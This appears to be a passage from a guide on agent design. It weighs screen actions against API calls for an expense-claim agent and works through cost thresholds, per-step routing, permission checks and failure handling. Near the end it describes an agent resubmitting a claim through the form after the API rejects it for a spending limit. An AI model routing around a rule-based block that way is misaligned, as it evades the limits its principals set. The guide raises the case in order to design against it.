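The main advantage of screen actions is still that they work for more tasks. Zhou and colleagues' test used only programs that already had commands, yet those commands could satisfy little more than a third of the checks.

The form also fills in default values and greys out options that don't apply, and some checks and warnings may appear only there.

An employer that builds its own commands also has to maintain them. If the supplier adds a required field to the form, a screen agent can usually read the new label and respond, but a custom command may fail or, worse, save an incomplete claim. The supplier maintains an official API, though the employer's own code may still need updating.

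A rough calculation shows when building a command is worthwhile. Let B be the cost of building it, U the yearly upkeep, s the saving per claim and Y the number of years in use. The number of claims per year, n, has to satisfy:

n × s × Y > B + (U × Y)

Suppose a command costs $1,000 to build and $300 a year to maintain, saves 50 cents per claim, and lasts three years. Its total cost is $1,900, so it pays for itself after 3,800 claims, or about 1,270 a year. A large company might file that many taxi claims in a month, but a company with 40 employees probably never will, so its agent should use the form. If the command also prevents errors, the threshold is much lower, since correcting one wrong claim can cost more than the agent saves on dozens of correct ones.

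These arguments favour screen actions for rare tasks, old software and steps where a warning might appear. They are weaker for a step that the agent repeats thousands of times and that a supplier's API fully supports. Wu and colleagues also found that ordinary updates to the six programs made them easier for agents to use, even though the updates weren't designed for agents, which makes the choice less stark.

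### A decision for each step

The designer doesn't have to choose one route for the whole task. The step table already divides the work into rows, and each row can have its own route:

1. **Look for a structured call that does the whole row.** File one test claim through the call and one through the form, then compare the saved records field by field. Any difference, such as a missing cost centre, is a gap in the call.
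2. **Check what permission the call needs.** If a call for creating a draft also gives access to everyone else's claims, it fails this check.
3. **Check what a person would see on the screen at this point.** If the form might show a warning, the agent needs to open the form before the claim goes in, even if a call fills in the fields.
4. **Use the call if it covers the row and its permissions are clear.** Otherwise, use the screen.
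5. **Decide what happens when the chosen route fails.** The right response depends on why it failed.

Suppose the employer's mail service offers a read-only connection, the policy is an ordinary web page, and the expense system has an API that can list the employee's claims, create drafts and attach files. Its call for submitting claims requires an administrator's account. The procedure then gives:

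| Rows | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.3 Find and save the receipt | Mail connection | It covers both rows and can't send or delete anything |
| 1.2 Read the total | Image of the receipt | The total may appear only in a photograph |
| 2.1–2.2 Find the account code | Text of the policy page | No call exists, and the page is mostly prose |
| 3.1–3.4 Create the draft and attach the receipt | Expense API | It covers every field and reaches only the employee's own claims |
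| 4.1 Compare the form with its sources | Screen | The form may show warnings that the API leaves out |
| 4.2 Look for new email | Mail connection | One search finds anything that arrived since row 1.2 |
| 4.3 Ask about a conflict | Chat with the employee | The answer has to come from a person |
| 4.4 Submit | Employee presses "Submit" on the screen | The call needs far more authority than one claim justifies |

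In this version, the employee's click both approves and submits the claim, so the harness doesn't have to detect which of the agent's clicks would file it. The agent can then use the API to read the claim number and the saved amount.

Mixing routes creates new ways to fail. If the API call that creates the draft times out, the draft may exist anyway, and an agent that switches to the form could create a second one. The agent should list the existing drafts before trying again by either route. If the form is open while the API changes the draft, the screen may show old values, and saving the form could overwrite the new ones. The agent should reload the form before comparing anything.

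When an action fails, the harness should let the agent try another method if a function is missing, but make it stop and ask if a rule blocked the action. For example, if the API has no field for the purpose of the trip, the agent can reasonably fill in that field on the screen. But if the API rejects the claim because the employee has reached a spending limit, submitting it through the form instead would be an attempt to get around the limit.

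The same rules and final-state check should apply to both routes. For each row, a single log should record which route the agent used, what it changed and where each value came from.

The designer should also repeat the procedure's first test every month, and after any update to the expense system, by filing the same test claim through the form and through the API. If the saved records no longer match, one of the routes has changed, and the agent should stop using the API for those rows until someone finds out why.
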